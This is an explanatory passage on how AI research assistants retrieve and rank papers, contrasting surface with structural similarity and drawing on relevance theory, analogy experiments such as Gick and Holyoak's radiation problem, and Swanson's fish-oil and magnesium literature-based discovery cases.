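# Recommending research by underlying ideas instead of surface similarity: what AI research assistants can find and how they may steer research

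## How research assistants choose which papers to show

An AI research assistant is software that uses a language model to find, rank and summarise papers for a researcher. The researcher types a question in ordinary language, and the assistant searches a collection that may hold tens of millions of papers and returns a short list, often with a written summary. Most assistants choose papers by their resemblance to the question, based on shared words, a shared subject and sometimes shared citations. This is a sensible way to find the literature on a topic, but a worse way to find work in another field that contains the idea the researcher needs.

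In an invented example, a researcher notices that a hospital emergency department treats fewer patients per hour once crowding passes a certain level. She asks an assistant how to prevent this. A survey on emergency department crowding and patient satisfaction contains nearly every word of her question but no remedy. A traffic engineering paper that never mentions hospitals describes the same problem on motorways, where fewer cars get through per minute once too many are on the road. The engineers prevent this with a traffic light on the slip road that lets cars on a few at a time. The hospital could try the same thing, holding patients who can safely wait at the triage desk and admitting them to the treatment area at a steady rate.

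The satisfaction survey has surface similarity to her question, meaning that it resembles the question in words, named methods or subject field. The traffic paper has structural similarity, meaning that the parts of the two problems relate to one another in similar ways, whatever the parts are called. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) count a feature as structural if it has a causal bearing on reaching the goal. In their example, a doctor must destroy a tumour with X-rays without harming the tissue around it, and a general captures a fortress by sending small units along several roads at once. The doctor can likewise use weak rays from several directions. The differences between a fortress and a tumour don't affect this plan, because it only requires a target in the middle of something. The number of X-ray sources is structural, because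 the plan would fail if the doctor had only one.

*Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a definition that software can apply, borrowing from structure-mapping theory, a psychological account of analogy. The paper describes a problem as a set of objects and the relations among them. Two problems are analogous if at least two objects in one have counterparts in the other and at least one relation still holds when the counterparts are substituted. In the invented example, patients correspond to cars, the treatment area to the motorway and the triage desk to the slip road, and the relation "too many of these in that space slows them all" holds in both problems.

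Many useless pairs would meet this standard, so Jung and colleagues also require that the papers share no topic and that one paper's contribution help solve the other's problem. The last requirement excludes many of the useless pairs. Cars can wait on a slip road, but a patient with a heart attack cannot wait at triage, and a researcher who missed this difference would draw a dangerous policy from a good analogy.

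The 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, which generate images and other data, required a way to turn a complicated distribution of data gradually into a simple one. A statistical physics paper about driving a system from one equilibrium state to another contains ideas that transfer to this problem. A paper on generative adversarial nets, another method for generating data, shares the 2015 paper's topic but has no ideas to transfer.

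### From the collection to the summary

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one assistant in enough detail to trace how it handles a question from start to finish. The assistant's collection holds 45 million open-access papers. The designers split each paper into 250-word blocks and attach the paper's title to every block, which gives about 234 million passages.

For each question, a retriever (the component that picks a short list of candidates from a large collection) selects the 100 passages closest to it by a numerical measure of similarity. A language model also turns the question into keywords, and the search service Semantic Scholar returns ten papers for each keyword, ranked by citation count. A web search adds ten more results. The candidate list then has between a hundred and a thousand passages.

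A slower, more capable reranker then scores each candidate against the question and reorders the list. OpenScholar keeps at most three passages from any one paper and includes the paper's citation count in the score. The top passages go to a language model, which drafts an answer with citations and writes up to three comments on the draft. It searches again where a comment identifies a gap, revises the answer, and then checks the citations.

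Other assistants combine these parts differently. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes a climate-science system in which a language model writes the queries, so the user's own words never reach the search engine. Two retrievers then return 50 candidates each, and the system merges the lists before reranking. The pipeline in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) adds candidates from the reference lists of papers it has already found. Ai2, a research institute, says that its assistant Asta also follows citations.

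Either variation could lead the hospital researcher to the traffic paper. The retriever might find it if the language model rewrites her question as "throughput falls when density passes a threshold". The assistant would also find it by following references if a hospital paper already cites it. Otherwise, whether the assistant finds it depends on how the retriever measures similarity, and there are two common ways to do that.

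### Matching words

The older way is to count shared words. The standard formula is BM25, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write as a sum over the words in the query:

score = sum of log(N / n) × f / (k × (1 − b + b × L) + f)

Here N is the number of papers in the collection, n is the number that contain the word, f is how often the word occurs in the paper being scored, and L is that paper's length divided by the average length. The designer sets the constants k and b, typically with k between 1.2 and 2 and b at 0.75.

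Suppose the collection has a million papers, with "crowding" in 1,000 of them and "patients" in 100,000. Using base-ten logarithms, "crowding" has a weight of 3 and "patients" a weight of 1, so the rarer word counts for more. Suppose the satisfaction survey is of average length and uses "crowding" three times and "patients" ten times. With k at 1.2, its score for those two words is 3 × 3/4.2 + 1 × 10/11.2, or about 3.04. If it used "patients" a hundred times, the score would rise only to about 3.13. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, call this levelling-off saturation. Once a word has appeared enough times, further repeats add hardly any evidence that the paper is about that subject.

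The traffic paper contains neither word, so its score is zero whatever the values of k and b. Searchers have to guess the words that the author used, a general problem that Jurafsky and Martin call vocabulary mismatch. In the theory behind BM25, Robertson and Zaragoza explicitly don't equate relevance with topic. They count a document as relevant if the user would like someone to point it out. But before anyone has judged any results, the formula uses only the query's own words as evidence and treats every other word as uninformative.

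### Matching embeddings

The newer method compares embeddings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text, and texts with closer lists are treated as more similar. Real embeddings are long. The system in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) uses 3,072 numbers for each passage of about 200 words. A simplified example needs only three numbers to show the arithmetic, one each for how much a text concerns hospitals, traffic, and flow that collapses under crowding.

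| Text | Hospitals | Traffic | Collapse of flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's question | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Satisfaction survey | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic paper | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the products, and dividing by the lengths of both lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. When no numbers are negative, the result runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (same direction). For the question and the survey it is 4 / (√5 × 2), about 0.89. For the question and the traffic paper it is 1 / (√5 × √5), or 0.20. The survey scores much higher, even though the question and the traffic paper have identical entries in the column that matters.

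Multiplying every number in the last column by four lowers the survey's score to 4 / (√20 × 2), about 0.45, and raises the traffic paper's to 16/20, or 0.80. The traffic paper now ranks above the survey, although the cosine formula hasn't changed. So embeddings don't inherently rule out matching papers by structure. The ranking depends on how much the numbers record about structure compared with topic.

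The numbers in a real embedding don't come with labels like these, so nobody can just pick a column and give it more weight. Training determines what the numbers capture, and a common way to train embeddings of scientific papers uses citations. Kulikowski (2026) points out in *Same Problem, Different Field* that this kind of training separates the fields by construction.

### Why the reranker cannot rescue a missed paper

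An embedding retriever is fast because it computes a list of numbers for every passage in advance. For a new question, it computes only one more list and compares it with the stored ones, which is quick. But the network processes the question and the passage separately. A reranker processes them together, so it can weigh each part of the passage against each part of the question. Jurafsky and Martin describe this as more accurate but impractical for a whole collection, since every new question would mean processing every document again.

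At one second per paper, a single machine would take about 520 days to check 45 million papers for one question, and a thousand machines would take half a day. Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) write in *OBLIQ-Bench* that running a powerful model over every document once or twice can be practical, but repeating that for every query is not.

The reranker therefore works only on the candidate list. Sharon and Hope (2026) rerank the top 100 candidates in *RATIO* and note that the retriever's success in filling that list limits how much reranking can gain. Suppose ten papers in the collection would help the hospital researcher and the retriever's list includes three of them. A perfect reranker would put those three at the top but could not add the other seven. If the traffic paper came 40,000th, it would not reach the reranker either, even if a capable model would have quickly recognised its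 value. The summary would also miss these papers, because the model that writes it works from the passages it receives.

Lengthening the list helps somewhat, but reaching a paper ranked 40,000th takes 40,000 slow comparisons. It is better to change the steps before the list is made. A designer can add structural information to each paper's stored embedding or description, which is practical because it takes a single pass over the collection. The assistant can also search with a different question.

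### Scoring a list of results

To compare assistants, researchers need a set of questions with known right answers. Suppose that three papers in the collection would help the hospital researcher, one of them the traffic paper, and that an assistant returns these five results:

| Rank | Result | Helpful? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crowding and patient satisfaction | no | 0 | 0 |
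| 2 | Nurse staffing at peak hours | yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | A history of triage | no | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Waiting-room design | no | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 5 | Discharging ward patients before noon | yes | 2/5 | 2/3 |

Recall@k is the share of the right papers that appear among the first k results. Here, Recall@1 is 0, Recall@2 is 1/3 and Recall@5 is 2/3. Precision is the share of the first k results that are right.

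Recall@5 would be the same if the two helpful papers were ranked first and second, though the researcher would much prefer that list. Average precision accounts for the order. It averages the precision at the rank of each helpful paper, using zero for any that are missing from the list. The list above scores (1/2 + 2/5 + 0) / 3, or 0.30. With the two helpful papers at the top, it would score (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67.

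*Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, part of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, uses that definition. Jurafsky and Martin divide by the number of right papers found instead, which gives the same list a score of 0.45. Average precision scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable if the papers use different versions.

Neither measure shows which of the right papers is missing. The assistant in the example found two out of three and missed the only one from another field. A test of cross-field search needs an answer key that takes field into account. Jung and colleagues do this by giving each query a single right answer that shares no topic with the paper the query came from. Recall@10 is then the share of queries for which that paper is in the top ten. The answer key still counts a helpful paper as a mistake if nobody marked it as right.

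### Three risks

Every stage of the pipeline has to leave out most of the literature. These omissions may not be random, which raises three separate concerns.

One possible effect is narrowing, a fall in the variety of work that a person reads or that a research community pursues. If the hospital researcher gets hospital papers every time she asks, she may stop coming across other fields. But a retriever that matched structure might bring her a paper from a traffic journal, which she would probably never have opened on her own. Whether an assistant narrows reading therefore depends on what people would have read without it.

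Judgments of relevance can also be biased. Language models often do the reranking, and a model might score a paper higher or lower for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, such as a famous author, a familiar style or its place in the list. Some designers add such signals on purpose. OpenScholar uses citation counts, and Aaron Tay reports in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* that the commercial assistant Consensus takes about 1,500 initial results, reranks them by match to the query, citations, recency and journal reputation, and cuts them to 20 in its "pro" mode. Citations may be a fair proxy for quality, but using them puts obscure papers from small fields at a disadvantage regardless of their content.

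The last worry is that assistants change which problems researchers choose to work on. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, treats retrieval as the foundation of any AI-assisted literature review because all the later synthesis depends on it. Sharon and Hope go further and argue that retrieval helps define which ideas human researchers and AI agents can reach. If thousands of people ask the same assistant similar questions and get the same 20 papers, those papers will tend to collect more citations, and an assistant that ranks by citations will then show them more often. This could happen even if each researcher reads more widely than before, since they could all be reading the same papers.

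## Theories of relevance and laboratory studies of analogy

BM25 and most embeddings roughly measure whether a paper is about the same subject as the question. Information scientists call this topicality and have argued for decades about how much of relevance it captures.

A paper can be on topic and still be useless to the hospital researcher, because she might have read it already or learned the same thing from another paper an hour ago. *Beyond topicality* (1982) treats topicality as necessary but not sufficient for relevance, because a relevant paper must also inform the person who asked. Whether it does depends on the other papers she has seen, so nobody can judge a paper's relevance in isolation.

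Green (1995), in *Topical relevance relationships. I. Why topic matching fails*, disputes that a relevant text must match the topic of the user's need. She accepts that topic is a major factor in relevance, but argues that information scientists had assumed a match was necessary without much reason. Her evidence includes searches that missed relevant texts, citations, and work that combines knowledge from several sources. For instance, a paper on forecasting influenza outbreaks could help the hospital researcher predict crowding even if it never mentions emergency departments.

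Green and Bean (1995), in *Topical relevance relationships. II. An exploratory study and preliminary typology*, examined whether a text can be relevant to a need without matching its topic. They picked headings at random from a published guide that lists religious passages by theme, and wrote a need that each heading might serve. They then counted the passages under the heading as relevant, whether or not their topics matched the need. This avoided the circularity of relying on topic searches, which mostly return texts on the topic. Some passages did match, while others had a broader or narrower topic, or one that plays a different part in the same situation, as a treatment does for a disease. The study shows that such relationships exist and have several forms, but a religious guide is too different from a research literature to show how often scientists need off-topic papers.

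Harter (1992), in *Psychological relevance and information science*, defines relevance without reference to topic. He borrows from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of everyday conversation, in which a remark is more relevant the more it changes what the listener thinks, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. His examples all come from his own reading: he explains how articles that weren't directly about his topics affected his thinking. Saracevic (2007), reviewing thirty years of work on relevance, objects that Harter never tested the idea and that Sperber and Wilson support theirs mainly with invented conversations.

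Harter's definition counts effort against relevance, which makes it harder for papers from distant fields to qualify. The traffic paper might change the researcher's thinking more than anything from her own field, but she would have to work through unfamiliar notation to find out. Under this definition, an assistant could make the paper more relevant just by explaining that the slip road corresponds to the triage desk.

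Saracevic counts topicality as one of five kinds of relevance. Each is a relation between a paper and something else, and the traffic paper does well on some and badly on others.

| Kind of relevance | What the paper has to fit | The traffic paper |
|---|---|---|
| System | The query, by the search system's own formula | Scores zero under BM25 |
| Topical | The subject of the question | Off topic |
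| Cognitive | What the reader knows and can follow | Good, if the idea is new to her and she can follow it |
| Situational | The task or problem she faces | Good, if some patients can safely wait |
| Affective | Her aims, motives and feelings | Depends on her patience with motorways |

### The case for staying on topic

Designers have a good practical reason to ignore most of that table. A search system receives a question but usually has no access to what the researcher already knows or what her hospital would allow, and both can change as she reads. Topic is easier to judge. Someone can decide once whether a paper concerns emergency departments, and designers can use that decision for years to compare systems. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson distinguished objective relevance, a logical relation between a request and a document, from subjective relevance, which is whatever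 the person asking takes it to be. Saracevic quotes his view that describing the subjective kind is "essentially intractable".

So far, the designers have the better record. In his companion review of the experiments, Saracevic (2007) attributes large improvements in search to decades of testing based on this narrow view. He also reports that researchers who studied users repeatedly promised to inform system design but mostly failed to do so.

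People judge relevance less consistently than this argument requires, though. In a test reported in 1956, two groups searched the same 15,000 documents for the same 98 requests. One group judged 2,200 documents relevant and the other 1,998, and after discussing their differences they still agreed on only 30.9%. In the later studies that Saracevic collects, agreement ranged from 24% to 72%.

The disagreement matters less than one might expect for comparing systems. Ellen Voorhees ranked 33 search techniques using different assessors' judgments, and then 74 more. The assessors overlapped on only about 30% of the relevant documents, but the rankings hardly changed. Disagreements seem to average out over fifty or so queries, but they don't for a single query like the hospital researcher's. A study of 100 queries about cystic fibrosis found no noticeable difference in average scores between four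 sets of judges, but many differences on individual queries.

In one study in Saracevic's review, 25 academics chose papers for their own work from 1,288 search results. The criterion they mentioned most often was topicality, followed by orientation, quality and novelty. But the results came from ordinary searches, which were unlikely to show them useful papers from other fields.

The argument for topic is weakest where it treats everything beyond topic as depending on someone's state of mind. Whether controlling arrivals would help a crowded department depends on how departments and roads work, and two people who disagreed about it could settle the matter with evidence. Swanson's objective relevance was a logical relation, which two texts can have without sharing a subject, and he later used such relations to join medical findings that nobody had connected. Structural similarity is objective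 in much the same way, and the psychological theory behind Jung and colleagues' definition of it explains in more detail what two problems must share.

### Structure-mapping

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, starts from the fact that the strength of an analogy doesn't depend on how many features two things share. "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 is much more like 2 than like 200. Similarly, a battery is like a reservoir because both store and release energy, and it's irrelevant to the analogy that both can be cylindrical.

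Her theory distinguishes three kinds of statement. An attribute is a statement about one object, such as YELLOW(sun). A relation is a statement about two or more objects, such as ATTRACTS(sun, planet). A higher-order relation connects whole statements. For example, CAUSE can link "the sun attracts the planet" to "the planet revolves around the sun".

To understand an analogy, a person pairs the objects of a familiar situation (the base) with those of the one she wants to understand (the target). She discards the objects' attributes and tries to carry the relations between them over to the target, replacing each base object with its partner. When she can't carry over every relation, she prefers those that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Gentner calls this preference systematicity.

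Her main example is the comparison of an atom to the solar system, where the sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron.

| Solar system | Atom |
|---|---|
| YELLOW(sun) | Discarded, because it is an attribute |
| ATTRACTS(sun, planet) | ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) |
| REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) | REVOLVES AROUND(electron, nucleus) |
| MORE MASSIVE THAN(sun, planet) | MORE MASSIVE THAN(nucleus, electron) |
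| HOTTER THAN(sun, planet) | Discarded, although it is a relation |

The last two rows have the same form, so something else must explain why mass carries over and heat doesn't. For a sun of mass M and a planet of mass m at distance R, the physics is

force = G × M × m / R² = m × a = M × A

where G is a constant and a and A are the accelerations of the planet and the sun. Because m × a equals M × A, the lighter body accelerates more, which is why the planet goes round the sun. If the planet were the heavier one, the sun would go round it. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution therefore constrain one another, and temperature appears nowhere in the equation. The atom obeys an equation of the same form, with electric charges replacing the masses in the first expression. Gentner doesn't assume that people know the equations. A vague sense that mass and motion are connected, and that heat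 has nothing to do with either, is enough.

A good mapping can still lead to a false conclusion. The relation between planets and the sun maps neatly onto electrons and the nucleus, but physicists gave up the idea that electrons travel in orbits like planets. Gentner (2025), in the review *Analogy*, describes analogy as an inductive process whose results need checking for consistent structure, conflict with known facts about the target and, where someone has a goal, relevance to that goal.

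Structure-mapping also depends on how much detail goes into the description. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, found a mismatch in the doctor and general pair. The general's army corresponds to the doctor's ray, but mines would destroy the army if it all went down one road, whereas a strong ray would itself destroy healthy tissue. The mismatch disappears in a less detailed description, where a full-strength attack along one path is impossible in both problems. Gick and Holyoak suggest that the best level of detail is the one at which the two problems correspond most closely.

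Holyoak later proposed that an analogy is similarity with respect to a goal. A search tool based on structure alone could write one description per paper and use it for everybody. If Holyoak is correct, the right description depends on the researcher's goal, so the tool would have to do some of that work after she asks her question.

### The radiation problem with and without a hint

Few people solve the doctor's problem unaided. The psychologist Karl Duncker tested 42 people, and only two thought of sending weak rays from several directions, both after prompting. In Gick and Holyoak's first experiment, ten students read the general's story and were told to use it. All ten found the solution, while none of the ten students without a story did. In a larger experiment without individual prompting, 76% of those who read the story found at least part of the solution, compared with 8% of those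 who didn't. A third group read about a general who sends troops down the same roads to put on an impressive parade. This story shares the solution but not the problem, and 49% of its readers succeeded.

All the story readers in these experiments knew that the story might help. To test whether students would use it without being told, Gick and Holyoak had them memorise the general's story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a test of recall, and then gave them the doctor's problem. They told 12 students that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of them solved the problem. Of the 15 students who weren't told, three solved it. Two of those three gave partial answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student noticed the analogy. Both groups had recalled about three-quarters of the general's story, so memory doesn't explain the difference.

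Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) explain that a person who solves the problem before the hint has both noticed the analogy and applied it, while a person who succeeds only after the hint could apply it but hadn't noticed it. In Pedone et al.'s (2001) summary of Gick and Holyoak's work, about 10% of people solved the problem without a story, about 30% solved it with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% solved it after the hint. On those figures, more than half of the people who could use the story missed its relevance until someone pointed it out. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, replicated the effect of the hint.

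In one variation, 20 students worked on the doctor's problem for ten minutes, stopped to read and recall the general's story, and then went back to the problem. Only 35% solved it at that point, and another 30% did so after a hint that the story was relevant, without explaining how. Most students didn't connect the story to the problem on their own, even though they read it in the middle of the task. This suggests that an assistant needs to put the traffic paper on the researcher's list and also tell her that it bears on her problem.

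Students who read the general's story also suggested fewer other solutions, an average of 1.17 against 2.12 for students with no story. Only 2% of them thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, against 28% of the others. Some students in the first experiment read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines, and 80% of them proposed cutting or tubing a path to the tumour, although the problem states that surgery is impossible. In the other groups, 43% did. Even a helpful story from a distant field can evidently narrow a person's thinking, and a misleading one can draw her towards a solution she has just read is impossible.

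### Recall by surface, judgment by structure

The radiation experiments show that people miss analogies, but not what they remember instead. In 1993 Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus had people read 32 short stories. About a week later, the same people read some new stories and wrote down any old story that came to mind. In one of the old stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. One new story had the same plot with different characters. A country fires badly aimed missiles at its neighbour, the neighbour offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace. Another new story had similar characters but a different plot, in which an eagle gives her feathers to a sportsman who then uses them to shoot her.

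When a new story had similar characters to an old one, participants recalled the old story slightly more than half the time, whether or not the plots matched. They recalled it roughly one time in ten when the stories had only the plot in common. Yet when they saw the pairs and rated how well conclusions from one story would hold in the other, they favoured pairs with matching plots. The stories they recalled most easily were therefore often ones they considered poor matches. Comparing two things seems to direct attention to structure. Gentner and Markman (1997) argue in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity* that people align the parts of two situations in this way even when they make ordinary judgments of similarity. But people can only do so once they have both situations in mind.

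In 1995, Forbus, Gentner and Keith Law built a computer model of reminding around this difference, called MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"). For every item in memory, the model stores a tally of how often each attribute and relation occurs. The first stage multiplies the tally for the new situation by the tally for each stored item, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It keeps the item with the highest total and any others within 10% of it. The second stage runs full structure-mapping on the items kept.

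Suppose the tally for the hospital problem has "patient" twice, "ward" twice, and "exceeds", "falls" and "causes" once each. The satisfaction survey has "patient" and "ward" twice each and none of the three relations, so its total is 2 × 2 + 2 × 2, or 8. The traffic paper has the three relations once each but no patients or wards, so its total is 3. That is below the cut-off of 7.2, so the traffic paper never reaches the second stage, which would have matched it easily. The tally counts relations but doesn't record how they connect, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same tally.

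MAC/FAC's two stages work like a retriever and a reranker. When its designers tested it on stories like Karla's, it retrieved surface matches more readily than pure analogies, as people do. A crude first stage is therefore enough to produce this pattern, however accurate the second stage is, though the result doesn't prove that human memory works this way.

### Experts and working scientists

Critics objected that memorising an experimenter's stories is nothing like ordinary thinking. Gentner's review describes how Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar got many more analogies when they asked people to produce a persuasive argument instead of taking a memory test. Other psychologists replied that the participants might have made up those analogies on the spot, in which case they would be weak evidence about memory. Trench and Minervino avoided this problem in 2015 by using popular films that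 participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They gave people a situation that paralleled one in a film and asked for a persuasive analogy. The film was retrieved and used by 70% of participants when the situation also resembled it on the surface, and by 30% when it didn't. Surface similarity therefore also affects the retrieval of memories formed outside the laboratory, although a substantial minority retrieved the film without it.

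Expertise has a larger effect on which similarities people notice. In 1981 Micheline Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser gave 24 textbook physics problems to eight doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course, and asked them to group the problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems by the physical law used to solve them, such as conservation of energy, so a spring problem and an inclined plane problem could end up together.

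The undergraduates in that study judged the problems by their surface features even though all the problems were in front of them and they had nothing to remember. People can judge Karla's story by its structure because everyone understands bargains and promises, but judging a physics problem by its structure requires knowledge of physics. Gentner reports that experts also become better at recalling purely structural matches within their field, perhaps because its technical terms name the structures. Expertise helps less when someone searches outside her field. The hospital researcher may well see crowding as a problem of flow, but she is a novice in traffic engineering and may judge its papers by their surface features.

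In the 1990s Dunbar also studied scientists at work by recording the weekly meetings of molecular biology laboratories, where he heard three to 15 analogies an hour. The scientists plainly didn't share the students' difficulty in producing analogies, but in a sample of about a hundred, all but a couple compared one piece of biology with another, often a gene or an experiment in a related organism. The scientists used the few distant analogies to explain ideas to colleagues, not to form hypotheses or fix experiments. The recordings don't let us tell whether distant analogies are of little use in daily research or are useful but seldom come to mind.

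The laboratory studies can't settle it either. Gick and Holyoak warn against generalising from one problem and a handful of stories. Their participants were students with a few minutes to spend on a puzzle that didn't matter to them, whereas a scientist may think about a problem for months and discuss it with colleagues who know other things. That should make a useful analogy easier to notice. On the other hand, the students had at most three stories to consider, and the experimenters had written one of them to fit the puzzle. Without a hint, 43% succeeded when the general's story was the only one and 20% when it came with two others, a difference that could be chance in samples this small. A scientist has millions of papers to choose from, most of which she has never read, and nobody has checked that any of them contains her answer. Dunbar could record only the analogies that somebody in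 the room thought of, not the ones that everybody missed.

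## Literature-based discovery: historical cases and later tests

A careful reader can sometimes find a missed connection in published papers. In 1986 Don Swanson found one between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood stops flowing to the fingers, usually in the cold. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients' blood tended to be too viscous and its platelets too prone to clump. Papers on diet reported that a fatty acid in fish oil reduces both viscosity and clumping. Nobody had yet suggested in print that fish oil might help these patients.

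Swanson compared the titles of papers on the two subjects by hand, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019). He also checked whether citations could have led either group of researchers to the other's work. In 25 papers central to the fish-oil half of the argument and 34 central to the Raynaud's half, he found no references that would have done so.

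### Undiscovered public knowledge

Swanson called this kind of finding undiscovered public knowledge, because anyone can read the papers but nobody has put them together. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, look for two literatures that are complementary, meaning that together they support a conclusion that neither supports alone. The literatures should also be noninteractive, meaning that they don't cite each other and other papers seldom or never cite them together.

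This definition covers only what is in print. A rheumatologist may well have thought of fish oil in 1980 and told nobody, and Swanson and Smalheiser accept that they can't rule this out. They regard the combined argument as a lead that may be worth investigating, not as proof.

They blame specialisation for the gaps. Scientists cope with a growing literature by splitting into new specialties, each small enough for one person to follow, but the number of possible connections between specialties grows much faster than their number. Doubling the number of specialties from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of pairs to search, from 499,500 to 1,999,000, although most of those pairs probably have no useful connection.

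### What later clinical work found

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) reported the first trial of the fish-oil idea soon afterwards. The researchers gave 32 patients 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and measured the blood flow in their fingers in progressively colder water. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease, benefited. At a later visit, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of 11 such patients on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

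Swanson took the trial as support for his main point, that unconnected literatures are a potential source of new knowledge. The trial is weaker support for fish oil as a treatment. DiGiacomo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05 for the comparison of five patients with one, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives about 0.16 for the same counts. This means that a split at least this unlikely would occur about one time in six even if fish oil did nothing. A 2009 review, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's*, found 20 randomised trials, of which only three tested essential fatty acids. High-quality trials of omega-3 supplements are still lacking.

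In 1988 Swanson published a second case, which linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven separate arguments. One involves spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that crosses the brain's cortex. Magnesium can inhibit these waves, and they may play a part in migraine. By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than 12 research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took supplements.

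The results of controlled trials are less clear. *Effects of Intravenous and Oral Magnesium on Reducing Migraine* (2016), a meta-analysis, describes the earlier findings as equivocal. *Magnesium in Migraine Prophylaxis* (2018), a systematic review, covers five placebo-controlled trials of prevention, and one of the two most reliable found a significant benefit. In November 2025 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Magnesium supplementation for migraine prophylaxis*, a protocol for a new review. Researchers evidently still considered Swanson's lead worth investigating after 37 years.

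### The ABC model as an algorithm

Both cases follow what information scientists call the ABC model. If some papers link A to B and others link B to C, but none links A to C, then A and C may be related. In the first case, A is fish oil, B is blood viscosity, and C is Raynaud's syndrome. Literature-based discovery, the field that grew out of these cases, uses the model in two ways.

Closed discovery starts with both A and C and looks for B, so it suits someone who already suspects a connection. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program for it called Arrowsmith, which a researcher uses as follows:

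1. Search the medical database Medline for papers on A, and separately for papers on C.
2. Check for papers on both. If there are any, read them first, because they may already answer the question.
3. Have the program list every word or phrase that occurs in titles from both sets, leaving out those on a stoplist, which is a list of words too common or vague to be useful.
4. For each remaining term, read the A titles next to the C titles.
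5. Where a pair of titles suggests an argument, read the papers.

Open discovery starts with A alone:

1. Collect the papers on A and extract the terms they use. These are the Bs.
2. For each B, collect the papers that use it and extract their other terms. These are the candidate Cs.
3. Discard every C that already appears in a paper with A.
4. Rank the rest, for instance by how many different Bs lead to each one.

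A search can also go from C to A. Swanson and Smalheiser usually start with a disease, which they call C, and look for an A that might affect it.

The inference can fail in either direction, even when both links are real. Umbrellas keep off rain and rain fills reservoirs, but umbrellas don't affect the water supply. A list of shared words also doesn't show how the terms are related. In *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*, Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025) accidentally reverse the fish-oil case, saying that patients have thin blood and fish oil thickens it. The shared term is still "blood viscosity", so the chain of terms is the same.

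An expert therefore has to work out whether a chain points to a benefit or a harm. Clinical evidence had suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect against Alzheimer's disease. In 1996 Smalheiser and Swanson found an indirect connection suggesting that the drug could make patients' thinking worse.

### How common terms flood the output

Suppose the hospital researcher runs an open search starting from emergency department crowding. The collection has a million papers, and 1,000 of them are about crowding. If a word has nothing to do with crowding, about one in a thousand of the titles that use it will be in her set by chance. She can compare that expected number with the actual one (the counts here are invented):

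| Title word | Titles in the whole collection | Expected in her set | Actually in her set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| study | 400,000 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| flow | 30,000 | 30 | 60 | 2 |
| queue | 2,000 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| bottleneck | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Following all four words would lead her to up to 433,000 papers, mostly because of "study". If she keeps only words that are at least five times as common as expected, "queue" and "bottleneck" remain, and they lead to at most 3,000 papers. These might include papers on traffic lights on slip roads, supermarket tills and the genetics of cheetahs. Both words lead to the slip roads, but only "queue" leads to the tills. Geneticists use "bottleneck" for a collapse in a population, so only that word leads to the cheetahs. Ranking by the number of linking words therefore puts the slip roads first.

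The open search can find the traffic paper, which BM25 missed, because the 1,000 papers on crowding supply words that she didn't type. But "flow" fails the test, so the filter removes any traffic paper that has "flow" in its title and neither of the other words, and she has no way of knowing that it was there.

In *Ranking Indirect Connections in Literature-Based Discovery*, Swanson, Smalheiser and Torvik (2006) ran Arrowsmith on the titles of magnesium papers and migraine papers published before the 1988 article. After they removed 365 common words, the two sets of titles still shared 1,410 terms. Only 43 of those, about one in 33, related to the article's eleven arguments.

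To shorten the list, they used the subject headings that indexers attach to every paper in Medline. "Ischemia", a shortage of blood supply, could be about the heart in a magnesium paper and the brain in a migraine paper, in which case the shared word probably means little. If the two papers also share headings, the connection is more likely to be real. Each term therefore gets a weight:

weight = 100 × h / (a × c)

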